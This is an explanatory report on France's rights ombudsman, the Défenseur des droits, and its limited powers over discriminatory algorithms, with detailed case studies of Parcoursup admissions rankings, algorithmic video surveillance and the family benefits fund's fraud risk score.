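# France's Défenseur des droits and algorithmic discrimination: influence, limits and criticism

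## What the Défenseur des droits can and cannot do about an algorithm

The Défenseur des droits is France's rights ombudsman and its national equality body, the public authority that handles complaints of discrimination. The name covers both the institution and the person who heads it. A constitutional revision of July 2008 created it, and in 2011 it took over the work of four older bodies, including the Halde, an anti-discrimination authority, and a national ombudsman dating from 1973. Its remit covers public services, discrimination, children's rights, police conduct and whistleblowers. The head is limited to a single six-year term, which no government can cut short. Claire Hédon took the post in 2020.

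Anyone can complain to the Défenseur des droits for free about a public service or, in cases of discrimination, a private company. Complaints can cover decisions made partly by software. For example, universities use formulas to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. CNAF, the family benefits fund, scores households to decide whose files to check first, and Facebook uses software to select who sees job advertisements. The Défenseur can investigate such systems, conclude that they discriminate and recommend changes, but it cannot force anyone to comply. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected its finding about the platform.

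### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law of 27 May 2008 defines direct and indirect discrimination, neither of which requires an intention to harm. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, origin or family situation. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

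If a program that sorts job applications lowers a candidate's mark because she is a woman, the discrimination is direct. If it instead lowers the mark of anyone with a career gap of more than a year, the rule is not based on sex, but it will probably disadvantage more mothers than fathers. The employer then has to show why the job requires the rule.

The same law splits the burden of proof. The claimant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. The defendant must then prove that objective reasons unrelated to discrimination justify the decision. (In criminal courts, the prosecution must still prove everything.) The split helps claimants a good deal, but the first step is harder when an algorithm is involved. A rejected candidate sees only her own result, and to suspect the program she would need to know how it treated hundreds of other people. Only the employer or its supplier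 has that information.

The Défenseur's powers of investigation can fill that gap. According to Marc Loiselle, who directs the institution's work on complaints about public bodies, the Halde began sending observations to judges partly to bring them evidence it had gathered itself, and partly to accustom them to the shifted burden of proof, which was then new to French law. His account appears in the Conseil d'État's *Le Défenseur des droits et le juge*, the proceedings of a colloquium that France's two highest courts held with the institution in February 2025.

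### What happens when the other side refuses

The Défenseur begins an investigation by demanding information. It can require documents and explanations from public bodies and, in discrimination cases, from private companies. It can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did eight times in 2025. This power matters for algorithms because people rarely complain about a score they do not know they have. If a body or company refuses to provide information, the Défenseur sends a formal notice and can then ask an urgent-applications judge to order disclosure. When an administration blocks an inspection of its premises, the administrative judge rules within 48 hours. Mireille Le Corre, the institution's secretary general, told the colloquium that the mere threat of going to the judge helps. If a criminal case is already open, the Défenseur needs the consent of the court or prosecutor before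 it investigates.

Most complaints go to mediation and never reach a formal investigation. Mediation is the only tool open to the institution's volunteer delegates around the country. According to its annual report, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the Défenseur des droits attempted 60,353 mediations among the files it closed that year and settled 72% of them. The report also gives a success rate of 89%, but that figure covers only March to December and excludes every case in which one side refused or gave up, so 72% is more informative for anyone facing an unwilling administration. Mediation can restore a family's benefit, but it is poorly suited to changing the formula that selected the family for a check.

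When an investigation finds a problem, the Défenseur's mildest response is a reminder of the law, a letter that explains the rules to the body concerned. The Défenseur sent 406 of these in 2025. Nothing follows automatically if the recipient ignores one.

A recommendation is more formal. The Défenseur can use one to seek a remedy in a single case, a change of practice, or a new law, and 100 of its decisions in 2025 contained recommendations. The recipient may decline to follow a recommendation but cannot challenge it in court, because the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in May 2019 that recommendations are not administrative decisions open to annulment. A complainant likewise cannot challenge the Défenseur's refusal to use its powers.

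After a refusal, the Défenseur can issue an injunction with a deadline. The annual report describes this as an order to take the necessary measures, but Le Corre described it only as an order to report back on what has been done, and said it carries no penalty. If the deadline passes without result, the last step is to publish a special report in the Journal officiel, the government gazette. The special report names the body concerned, which ordinary published decisions usually do not. Le Corre called this naming and shaming, and said that it too was a form of influence.

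Where discrimination amounts to a crime, the institution can propose a criminal settlement in which the offender pays a sum and compensates the victim. This is the closest it can come to imposing a fine. Both parties must agree and the public prosecutor must approve, so a company that denies the discrimination can refuse the settlement.

The Défenseur's remaining option is to file observations in someone else's lawsuit, giving a legal opinion and any evidence it has collected. It is not a party and seeks no remedy. The judge must hear it if it asks to speak, but is free to disregard what it says. It also needs an existing lawsuit, and in practice it intervenes when a person who complained to it has sued over the same matter. It publishes its observations only after judgment, to avoid interfering with the case, so a dispute over an algorithm may last years before the public can read them.

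Unlike the Défenseur des droits, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, can order an organisation to change or stop the way it processes personal data, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it considers a narrower legal question, whether a system complies with data protection law, and a system can comply and still disadvantage women. French law also exempts the state's own data processing from the CNIL's fines, so the CNIL can issue an order to a ministry that runs an algorithm but cannot fine it.

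### The argument for persuasion

The Défenseur des droits cannot impose sanctions, but it says two powers make it an authority: a "power to know", its right to obtain information, and a "power to make known", through recommendations, reports and court observations. Le Corre argued that this limit, which some people see as a flaw, reflects a division of labour in which judges punish what persuasion has failed to resolve. Olivier Renaudie, a law professor who sits on one of the institution's advisory panels, added that a body without coercive power has to inspire trust. In his view, it does so through its independence, a procedure that hears both sides, and panels whose members come from varied careers.

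One of Le Corre's own examples shows the institution using its power to know effectively, though its recommendations did not solve the problem. In September 2022 it learned that 58 teenagers in Grigny, south of Paris, had no secondary school to go to at the start of term. It opened an inquiry, questioned the education ministry, and established that the national figure exceeded 20,000. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Claire Hédon, Défenseure des droits* (2024), the record of a parliamentary hearing that October, describes what followed. Hédon told deputies that, following her recommendations, a ministry circular of early 2023 required that every pupil receive an offer by the end of July. On the eve of the 2024 school year, however, the number without a place had risen to more than 27,000.

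Persuasion worked better in a court case about rules that kept people with HIV out of the police and gendarmerie. The Défenseur filed observations arguing that the rules were discriminatory, and the Conseil d'État called the parties to an oral hearing during its investigation. Immediately afterwards, the administration decided to change the rules, and the court found that it had nothing left to decide.

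Trust in the institution is also less secure than Renaudie's account suggests. At the 2024 hearing Pascale Bordes, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement national, asked Hédon whether she defended all citizens or only some of them. Sophie Vaginay, of the allied UDR group, called her annual report completely slanted. They were arguing about squatters and landlords, and Hédon replied that she defended everyone's rights. But the institution relies on moral authority, and it loses some of that authority when part of parliament disputes its impartiality.

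### How often judges agree

If judges are meant to supply the force the Défenseur lacks, it matters how often they take its side. In 2019, they followed 70% of its 141 court observations. The key figures for 2025 list 120 decisions to file observations but give no success rate.

Two senior judges doubt that anyone can meaningfully calculate how often courts follow the Défenseur. Jean-Michel Sommer, who presides over the employment chamber of the Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court, searched 13 years of the court's judgments and found about 150 that mentioned the Défenseur. The judgments do not record the Défenseur's position, and he concluded that whether the court followed it "is not measurable". Jean-Philippe Mochon of the Conseil d'État tried a similar count for his own court and thought the result too weak to share. Some cases settled a principle while others settled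 only a single dispute, and judges sometimes accepted the Défenseur's reasoning but not its conclusion, or the reverse.

The 70% figure indicates that judges take the institution seriously, but the cases Mochon cited show that it is a poor guide to how often a discriminatory practice stops. In October 2023 the Conseil d'État agreed with the Défenseur that French police had carried out discriminatory identity checks and that these were not isolated incidents. It then refused to order the reforms that the Défenseur supported, saying that redesigning public policy is not a court's job. That case could be counted as a win or a loss. The HIV case, in which the rules changed and the court decided nothing, might not be counted at all.

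Judges also seldom ask for its help. Loiselle reported that across 2023 and 2024 the administrative courts received 118 sets of its observations, three of which they had requested. The civil and criminal courts received 122 and had requested none. An exception came in 2024, when Mochon's chamber invited the Défenseur to a hearing on whether drivers can effectively contest parking charges now that checks are largely automated. The institution had already published detailed work on the subject.

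### The case for stronger powers

The two outside lawyers on the colloquium's first panel both wanted to give the Défenseur more legal weight. Renaudie proposed letting it refer laws to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes respect the Constitution. Antoine Lyon-Caen, a barrister at the highest courts, wanted a complaint to the Défenseur to suspend the time limit for suing, which it currently does not do. Sommer warned that employees could lose their rights by oversight, because other employment claims expire sooner than the five years allowed for discrimination at work. Both changes would help claimants, but the Défenseur would still be unable to issue binding decisions.

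The institution's own view of the courts supports a more direct argument for binding powers. At the 2024 hearing, Danièle Obono, a deputy of the left-wing La France insoumise, quoted to Hédon the institution's description of discrimination litigation as "difficult, rare and little dissuasive". Obono was asking about a single code of anti-discrimination law, but the description weakens Le Corre's defence. If the judge is the one who punishes, but cases seldom reach a judge and deter few defendants when they do, an organisation that refuses a recommendation runs little risk. That seems especially true of algorithms, where evidence is hardest for a claimant to get.

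### Money and workload

Gérald Darmanin, then justice minister, told the colloquium that the Défenseur should become "a key authority" on algorithmic decisions and their biases. He added that it would have to be given the resources for that role.

The institution's resources have grown slowly. Parliament voted it €30.9 million for 2025, or roughly 45 cents per inhabitant, and by the end of the year it had €30.2 million available. Its finance chief said it had to save about €500,000 during the year. The Défenseur des droits says that its budget, relative to population, is among the lowest in Europe. About 70% of the money went on salaries. Of the €8.4 million spent on running costs, 42% went on allowances for the volunteer delegates and 5%, about €420,000, on studies and surveys. Any outside testing of an algorithm would most likely be funded from the studies and surveys budget.

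The Défenseur des droits' authorised staff posts rose from 256 in 2024 to 262 in 2025, and its delegates from 640 to 650. Demand rose much faster. The institution received 138,000 complaints in 2023. In 2025 it received 165,011 complaints and requests for information, 17% more than in 2024, according to its *Dossier de presse* (2026), the press kit for the annual report. Its court observations fell from 143 in 2023 to 118 in 2024, then rose slightly to 120 in 2025. It issued 268 formal decisions in 2025, about one for every 600 complaints and requests.

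Most of the pressure on the Défenseur des droits is unrelated to discriminatory software. Complaints about the rights of foreigners rose from around 6,000 in 2019 to more than 50,000 in 2025, when they made up 41% of the total. Over three quarters of them concerned the renewal of residence permits. Hédon told deputies in 2024 that without government action her institution risked becoming overwhelmed and unable to answer people. Work on algorithms competes with these complaints for the same lawyers. It is hard to say how many lawyers do this work, because the key figures and staffing tables for 2025 give no figures for employees who work on algorithms or for complaints about algorithms.

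### What European law adds

Article 77 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights demand the documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems, where they need it to do their job. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system breaches those rights, the authority can ask the market surveillance authority, which polices products under the Act, to organise a technical test. The high-risk list includes systems for university admissions, public benefits and targeting job advertisements. However, a simple formula written by a human may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and so outside Article 77.

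The Défenseur can already demand any documents an organisation has, but that is of limited use if nobody recorded how the system was built or tested. The AI Act requires providers to document this, and access to that documentation would be a real gain for the Défenseur. France has named the Défenseur as one of its Article 77 authorities, and the right of access needs no French statute because the Act is a regulation. Le Corre thought the institution could take on the role without changing its founding law.

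The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 77 and for the duties on most high-risk systems, but the timing is now less certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone those duties, and the annual report, published in April 2026, describes parts of the Act as in question. A right to read the documents is of little use until providers have to produce them. Meanwhile the Défenseur chairs a working group on AI at Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, which trains its members to handle cases of algorithmic discrimination.

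The second piece is a pair of directives, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, that set minimum standards for equality bodies, including independence, adequate resources and powers of investigation. Member states had until June 2026 to adopt the national measures needed to give the directives full effect. Two months before that deadline, the annual report described the process as still under way. Le Corre believed that France could meet the standards, as well as the requirements of the AI Act, within existing law, but stressed that new tasks must come with enough staff. The directives let each country choose between an equality body that gives non-binding opinions and one that issues enforceable decisions, so France can comply fully without making the Défenseur's recommendations binding.

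## Recommendations to government, from Parcoursup in 2018 to November 2026

Parcoursup is the longest test of whether French governments act on the Défenseur des droits' advice about algorithms. The platform opened in January 2018, and more than 812,000 people created files on it in its first year. It replaced Admission post-bac (APB), whose software ranked applicants for oversubscribed university courses by education district, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties by drawing lots. In August 2017 the CNIL gave the higher education ministry formal notice to bring APB into line with data protection law, mainly because the software alone made the decisions. The law of March 2018 that created Parcoursup moved the ranking from national software to committees in each institution.

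### How a local algorithm ranks applicants

The committees usually work with a spreadsheet. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), its official commentary on a ruling about the platform, describes the version the ministry supplies. Each applicant has a row and each criterion a column. Some columns hold school marks, which the committee weights with coefficients, and others draw on a form the applicant's teachers fill in. One compulsory column holds a mark the committee gives after reading the file. The spreadsheet turns the numerical criteria into a provisional ranking, which sets the order in which the committee examines the files. Members can raise a mark by hand if they leave a comment. About half the courses used this tool in 2019, and the rest could use other software or none.

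Parcoursup's own ethics and scientific committee disliked calling what it considered ordinary spreadsheets "local algorithms", and pointed out that the law requires individual review of every file. But a coefficient has the same effect on an applicant's rank in a spreadsheet as in a more sophisticated program. In February 2020 the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, found that the committees reviewing applications were increasingly automating their work.

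National software then sends out the offers, following the committees' rankings but adjusting them for a minimum share of scholarship holders and a maximum share of applicants from outside the district. The ministry published the software's code in May 2018, but this was of limited use to rejected applicants because the code did not show how a committee had ranked them.

The most contested criterion is the applicant's lycée, or upper secondary school. Suppose a committee multiplies marks from lycées it considers demanding by 1.1. An applicant from one of them with 14 out of 20 then gets 15.4 and ranks above someone with 15 from an ordinary lycée. The rule does not mention addresses, but the state assigns most pupils in general and technological lycées to a school near home, and French law prohibits discrimination based on where people live. If the coefficient lowers the ranking of applicants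 from poorer suburbs without good justification, it may be indirect discrimination.

A serious argument for taking the lycée into account is that some schools mark more severely than others. Frédérique Vidal, the minister at the time, said that one Paris university used the information to avoid penalising pupils from certain strict lycées. In January 2019 the ethics committee invited the ministry to consider correcting marks by school, according to *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019), by the education news agency AEF info. A correction based on measured differences in marking would be easier to justify than a bonus for a school's reputation, but nobody outside an admissions committee can tell which it is using unless it publishes its method.

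### What the Défenseur asked for in 2018 and 2019

In his first Parcoursup decision, 2018-323 of December 2018, the Défenseur des droits (2018), then Jacques Toubon, examined the platform's treatment of applicants with disabilities, not local algorithms. He had taken up the subject on his own initiative. The ministry had created support teams for these applicants but published the instructions only three days before the deadline for completing applications. Toubon asked it to make the support effective, to ensure that committees did not penalise unusual school careers, and to consider giving applicants with disabilities priority places in each district before the end of the general procedure.

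Vidal had replied during the investigation that no national system of support existed before the reform, and that applicants could now ask the head of their education district to reconsider their case. By the ministry's count, 1,022 people did so in 2018 and 980 received an offer, although the figures also cover top athletes and people with family responsibilities. Vidal promised the Défenseur an assessment of the scheme but did not send it.

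Decision 2019-021, of January 2019, dealt with the rankings. A senator, the head of the Seine-Saint-Denis département and a group of unions and associations, including the student union UNEF, had complained about secrecy and possible discrimination. The Défenseur des droits (2019) wrote to eight institutions in Paris, but only four sent observations. One university admitted that its committees had given a fixed bonus to every Paris lycée because they wrongly thought they had to enforce the limit on applicants from outside the district. The investigation found no fully automated procedure, but most of the universities had not supplied the information requested about how they handled applications. The decision mentions no formal notice or court application to obtain the missing answers, although the Défenseur can use both.

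Toubon made five recommendations:

- publish all information about how committees process and assess applications, including by algorithm, before students receive their places;
- remind institutions to state their local requirements precisely;
- remove obstacles to studying in another district, especially around Paris;
- harmonise the admission of scholarship holders, whose minimum share was as low as 2% in some Paris law courses;
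- study why applicants from technological and vocational streams fared worse, and improve their access.

He was more cautious about the lycée criterion. He wrote that committees could never use it to reject applicants from less prestigious schools, and that favouring applicants by their school's location could amount to discrimination if it excluded others. But he did not recommend abolishing the criterion, and asked only that the ministry consider a ban as part of its own plans to anonymise applications.

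Vidal had defended secrecy in October 2018, before the decision, arguing that rejected applicants could already ask for the criteria and the academic reasons behind their result, which was more than APB had offered. She also said that the secrecy of the committees' deliberations protected their independence, and that weakening it would encourage institutions to replace human judgement with automatic decisions. Toubon answered that publishing the criteria and the method would reveal nothing about what a committee thought of any particular applicant. He added that students choosing courses could not find out how much each criterion counted until the procedure was over.

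### What changed, and who changed it

The ministry made one change before the decision came out. From 2019 it treated the whole Paris region as a single area when limiting outside applicants. Vidal did this after the interim findings of Laurent Lafon, a senator she had asked to study the question. His work is therefore the more direct cause, although the Défenseur had already written to her. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, 11.6% more pupils from the Créteil district, in the eastern suburbs, then accepted a place in Paris.

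A decree of 26 March 2019 partly met the first recommendation. It added the "general criteria" for examining applications to the information students see on the platform, but not the weight of each criterion. Toubon had given the ministry two months to respond, and the decree came a little over two months after his decision. That timing makes some influence plausible, but the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary mentions both texts without attributing the decree to the decision.

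The larger change came from UNEF's lawsuits. The union asked universities for their ranking methods and the source code used to apply them, and several refused. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the Université des Antilles to hand them over, but in June 2019 the Conseil d'État overturned the order. It held that the 2018 law gave access only to applicants, and only to the criteria applied to their own file. In two other cases, against the universities of La Réunion and Corsica, UNEF challenged the law itself, and the Conseil d'État sent the question to the Conseil constitutionnel.

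On 3 April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law on condition that each institution publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it used and the extent to which it used algorithms. It recognised for the first time a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, based on article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. It accepted that the secrecy of deliberations could justify limits on that right, but found it disproportionate to deny this information to everyone except the applicants once the round was over.

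Both sides claimed victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) declared the end of opacity, while the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2020) presented the ruling as confirming the existing procedure. The ministry had the stronger case on the narrower question of software. In July 2020 the Conseil d'État ruled on UNEF's cases again, and the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale (2020) reported in its legal newsletter that the judgment confirmed that there was no right to obtain the committees' algorithms.

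The Défenseur des droits had at most a supporting role in this case. It does not appear among the interveners, who included La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association. In November 2018, two months before decision 2019-021, UNEF had already received the two refusals at issue. The commentary cites Toubon's recommendation, but alongside similar criticism from the Cour des comptes and CADA, the authority on access to official documents. The judges did not follow him on the central disagreement. They accepted Parliament's view that the criteria could not be separated from the judgement of each file, and required publication after the round, whereas he had wanted it before.

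UNEF itself thought the recommendation needed to be followed up. AEF info's *L'Unef, le Snesup-FSU, le SAF, l'UNL et la FCPE vont de nouveau* (2020) reports that on 2 March 2020, eight days before the constitutional hearing, the union and its allies announced a new complaint asking the Défenseur to question the government again about local algorithms. The complainants used the Défenseur and the courts at the same time, and the court, not the Défenseur, produced an obligation.

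### Buffet and the protests of autumn 2026

François-Noël Buffet, a former senator for the conservative party Les Républicains, succeeded Claire Hédon in July 2026 and called objections to his appointment exaggerated. On 18 November he presented a report on children's rights in the digital world. He asked the education ministries to guarantee real human involvement in allocating places, ensure the "effective" publication of local criteria, and remove the lycée criterion, according to *Parcoursup* (2026), an article by the parliamentary television channel LCP. The last request goes further than Toubon's. The report also shows some continuity between Hédon and Buffet, since work on it began under her, according to *Numérique*, an article in the social affairs weekly ASH.

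By then the government had already promised to publish the criteria, under pressure from protests. Lycée pupils had been protesting since late September about timetables, class sizes and teacher shortages, and Parcoursup had become another target. On 5 October, when between 400 and 500 schools were blocked, Carbonnet's *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had written to his ministers asking for more transparency on the platform. Boursorama's *"Transparence" de Parcoursup* (2026) reported that Philippe Baptiste, the higher education minister, was ready for deep changes on transparency but dismissed calls to abolish the platform as "chemically pure" demagoguery.

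Six days later, on 26 October, the government also gave way on abolition. The Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d'élèves par classe* (2026) announced that a new system would replace Parcoursup in 2028. For the 2027 round, the government promised to make every course's criteria public and understandable and to explain each refusal, which is close to what Toubon had requested nearly eight years earlier. The announcement came three weeks before Buffet's report, so it cannot be a response to him, and the government is not known to have replied to his request about the lycée criterion.

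High school, student and trade union organisations walked out of a meeting on replacing Parcoursup in protest at the presence of far-right and employers' representatives, according to Journal du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026). In *Comité de réforme Parcoursup*, a teachers' union account, Venetitay (2026) also blames unsatisfactory answers from the government. It is not yet clear whether the new system will still let committees consider an applicant's lycée.

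The problem behind the recommendation on scholarship holders also remains unresolved. According to RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026), the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute, found in an October 2026 note that some courses still miss their quotas while the system gives certain candidates "excessive priority". The institute proposes applying the quotas throughout the admissions round, adjusting priorities as candidates accept or decline offers.

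### Recommendations for all algorithms

Between 2020 and 2024 the Défenseur des droits extended its advice from Parcoursup to algorithms in general. In a 2020 joint statement, it and the CNIL called for training for the people who design and buy these systems, research into measuring bias, stronger transparency rules, and assessments of discriminatory effects before and during use. In a 2022 opinion on the draft AI Act, it and Equinet asked for equality assessments throughout a system's life, accessible complaint procedures, and binding equality duties for developers and users.

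The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains part of this. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems, and people can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act omits the general equality duty. Many equality bodies, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament also wanted such safeguards, so the Défenseur's separate effect is impossible to isolate.

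The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) called for three safeguards in French administration. These were human intervention that amounts to more than approving the software's result, a proper explanation for the person concerned, and publication of the rules the software applies. Much of the last request was already law. Since 2016, French administrations above a certain size have had to publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions, and to explain on request which data and weightings they used. For most public services, the remaining problem is therefore compliance, but Parliament gave Parcoursup's committees a special exemption in 2018.

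The AI Act also creates a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers adopted the Act before the 2024 report appeared. The table lists what happened after each recommendation separately from what seems to have caused it.

| Recommendation | Response | Main cause | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish committees' criteria before students receive places (2019) | General criteria before applications; fuller criteria after the round | 2019 decree and UNEF's court case | Government promises clear criteria for the 2027 round, after school protests |
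| Make it easier to study in another district (2019) | Single area for the Paris region | Ministerial decision after a senator's interim findings | Change in place since 2019 |
| Consider banning the lycée criterion (2019) | No ban | None | Buffet asks for its removal |
| Assess discriminatory effects (2020, 2022) | Fundamental rights assessments in the AI Act | EU negotiations with many participants | Start date uncertain |

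### Algorithmic video surveillance

The second test concerns software that analyses camera footage in real time. The Défenseur's main position predates the Olympics bill and comes from a 2021 report on biometric technologies, which identify or assess people by their bodies or behaviour. In it, Hédon warned that errors could affect some groups more than others and that surveillance could discourage people from exercising their freedoms. She recommended extending a ban on facial recognition in drone footage to other forms of police surveillance. She also called for regular checks for discriminatory effects and wanted authorities to consider less intrusive methods first.

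The law of May 2023 on the Paris Olympics authorised an experiment with this software at large sporting, festive and cultural events. Police and transport operators could use it to detect predefined situations, such as an abandoned object, a crowd surge or a person entering a forbidden area. The government said this would help officers notice danger among thousands of images without identifying anyone. Parliament prohibited facial recognition and the use of biometric data in the experiment, required human control, and told developers to use representative data and guard against bias.

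These conditions resemble the Défenseur's advice, but the CNIL had recommended similar safeguards, and the government had ruled out facial recognition from the start. The conditions also apply only to the experiment. Parliament did not adopt the wider ban on facial recognition in police surveillance that Hédon had proposed.

La Quadrature du Net wanted Parliament to reject the software. In its view, a program that isolates people in a crowd and classifies how they move is processing biometric data, even if it never identifies them by name. The association also argued that software which flags people for lingering in public places would most affect the people who spend the most time there, including the homeless. On this view, safeguards like those the Défenseur proposed would make a harmful practice look acceptable. The disagreement is about whether the danger comes from identification and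 biased errors, which rules can reduce, or from the automated analysis of behaviour itself, in which case more accurate software would not help.

In January 2025 the administrative court in Grenoble ruled for the association against Moirans, a small town that used video analysis software outside the Olympic experiment, and found that use unlawful. An official evaluation of the experiment in early 2025 found uneven results, with abandoned objects especially hard to detect, but the government still sought to extend it. The Conseil constitutionnel struck out a first extension in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the transport security bill that contained it. Parliament then extended the experiment until the end of 2027 through the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

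## The family benefits risk score and La Quadrature du Net

In September 2017 Jacques Toubon, then Défenseur des droits, published a report on the campaign against benefit fraud, five years before La Quadrature du Net began asking for the software used in benefit checks. He warned that benefit offices could treat an honest mistake or a forgotten form as fraud, and that the people they suspected had too few safeguards. He was mainly concerned with what happened to people during and after a check. CNAF, the family benefits fund, had been scoring households since 2010 to decide which ones to check, but the score became a public controversy only after outsiders obtained some of its code.

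### How outsiders obtained the code

French law lets anyone request documents, including source code, from a public body. In 2022 La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the program that calculates the score. CNAF refused to release the version in use, and that December CADA, the document-access authority, accepted the refusal because the score can help uncover fraud. In March 2023 CNAF handed over parts of older versions. The association's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, recounts these events in *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief filed in court in December 2025.

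According to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, France Info reported in December 2022 that a 2012 CNAF circular had recommended targeting people born outside the European Union. La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of the old code on 27 November 2023 and called the scoring discriminatory towards the poorest recipients. A week later, the newspaper Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published their own investigation.

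With a complete program, the association can enter invented households and see which kinds score highest. It could do this for the old versions, but had to rely on inference for the version in use.

Stéphane Troussel, head of the Seine-Saint-Denis département, who had also complained about Parcoursup, referred the score to the Défenseur on the basis of Le Monde's findings. In February 2024 more than twenty associations asked the benefit offices to stop using such algorithms. A month later the deputy Murielle Lepvraud complained in a published parliamentary question that neither the government nor the benefits system seemed to be acting. The Défenseur's known decision on the score came in October 2025, in a lawsuit that others had brought.

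### From household data to a check

Every month CNAF's software calculates more than 13 million scores from data on more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The data cover who lives in each household, what they earn, which benefits they receive and how often their situation has changed. Older code also counted emails to the benefit office and the days someone logged in to its website.

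Each characteristic has a positive or negative weight, called a coefficient. The coefficients in the old code ran from −0.81 to +0.89, according to the deputy Catherine Couturier's written question *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. The software adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated risk that the household has been overpaid for more than six months, by a total of more than €600.

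The version in use since January 2026, known as the 2025 model, combines two calculations. The first covers months before March 2025, when recipients filled in their own income declarations. The second covers the months since, when declarations have come pre-filled with data from employers and other payers. Checks go back two years, and the software weights each calculation by the share of that period it covers. The first will therefore drop out in March 2027, as CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee.

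The effect of each characteristic can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is the exponential of its coefficient. This ratio multiplies the odds of an overpayment (the chance that a household has one divided by the chance that it does not). Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, the associations' brief of January 2026, lists the new model's ratios. In the second calculation, the ratio for average benefits above €1,400 a month is 2.9.

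If an otherwise identical household with very small benefits has a 5% risk, its odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 2.9 gives 0.153, which is a risk of about 13% (0.153 divided by 1.153). If the household also has a child over 19, with a ratio of 2.1, the risk rises to about 24%. An income of twice the minimum wage has a ratio of 0.4, which alone would cut the original 5% to about 2%. The 5% is only an illustration. The first calculation gives a lower ratio, 1.9, for the same level of benefits.

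Each local benefit office, or CAF, then gets a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score, and its staff decide which to check. Some checks involve only documents. In others an inspector visits the home, reads the household's papers and may question the neighbours. The associations say that most checks triggered by the score are home visits. Vincent Dubois, a sociologist whom CNAF commissioned to study its inspections, found that inspectors tended to presume fraud because a file had been selected.

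CNAF gave the court a table showing how the chance of a check rose with the score under the previous model, from 2018. Within a year, offices had checked 28% of households scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63% of those above 0.9. The associations object that the table hides part of the effect by combining different kinds of check and offices with different cut-offs.

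CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, supports them on this point, recording that offices checked almost all of the top 1% of scores. That is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure unless well over 1% of households score above 0.9.

### Who gets the highest scores

In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians gave the ethics committee a study of the households the score selects. Some of the associations suing CNAF sit on that committee, and they filed the study in court. The table gives some of the study's figures for the 2018 model.

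| Household | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receives RSA, the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Main recipient unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

Single parents also made up 49% of the top 1% of scores, although they accounted for 27% of long and large overpayments. An accurate model could produce a similar gap, so the gap alone does not prove that the model exaggerates their risk. According to the minutes, 31% of single-parent files contain a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. When a list keeps only the riskiest files, a group with above-average risk makes up a larger share of the list than of all overpayments.

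A better test would check whether inspectors find overpayments equally often among single parents and other households with the same score. The minutes contain no such comparison. Even equal rates would not settle the legal question, because an accurate rule can still be indirect discrimination.

### What the associations ask for in case 498440

In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France and the social workers' association ANAS, asked the Conseil d'État to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. Ten more groups, among them the trade union confederation CGT and the digital rights network EDRi, intervened in their support in November 2025, and all 25 want a ban.

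They allege indirect discrimination on several grounds, including sex, family situation, origin, disability and economic vulnerability. French anti-discrimination law protects people whose economic situation makes them particularly vulnerable. This protection is highly relevant to a score that rises with the benefits a household receives. CNAF replies that being a student, being out of the workforce or receiving housing benefit is not a protected characteristic.

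The associations also allege direct discrimination, arguing that the formula itself uses protected characteristics to raise the score. In the 2014 version, a recent separation, divorce or bereavement had an odds ratio of 1.85, and women head about 95% of the single-parent households that CNAF pays. CNAF answers that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The associations accept that use but object to using the information to select people for checks, which they say treats those people worse.

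The claim of direct sex discrimination looks weaker against the 2025 model. Its work-status variable puts 98% of single-parent families in a category with an odds ratio of 1, which neither raises nor lowers their score. The claim about economic vulnerability is stronger, since the model explicitly raises the score of households receiving RSA or larger benefits.

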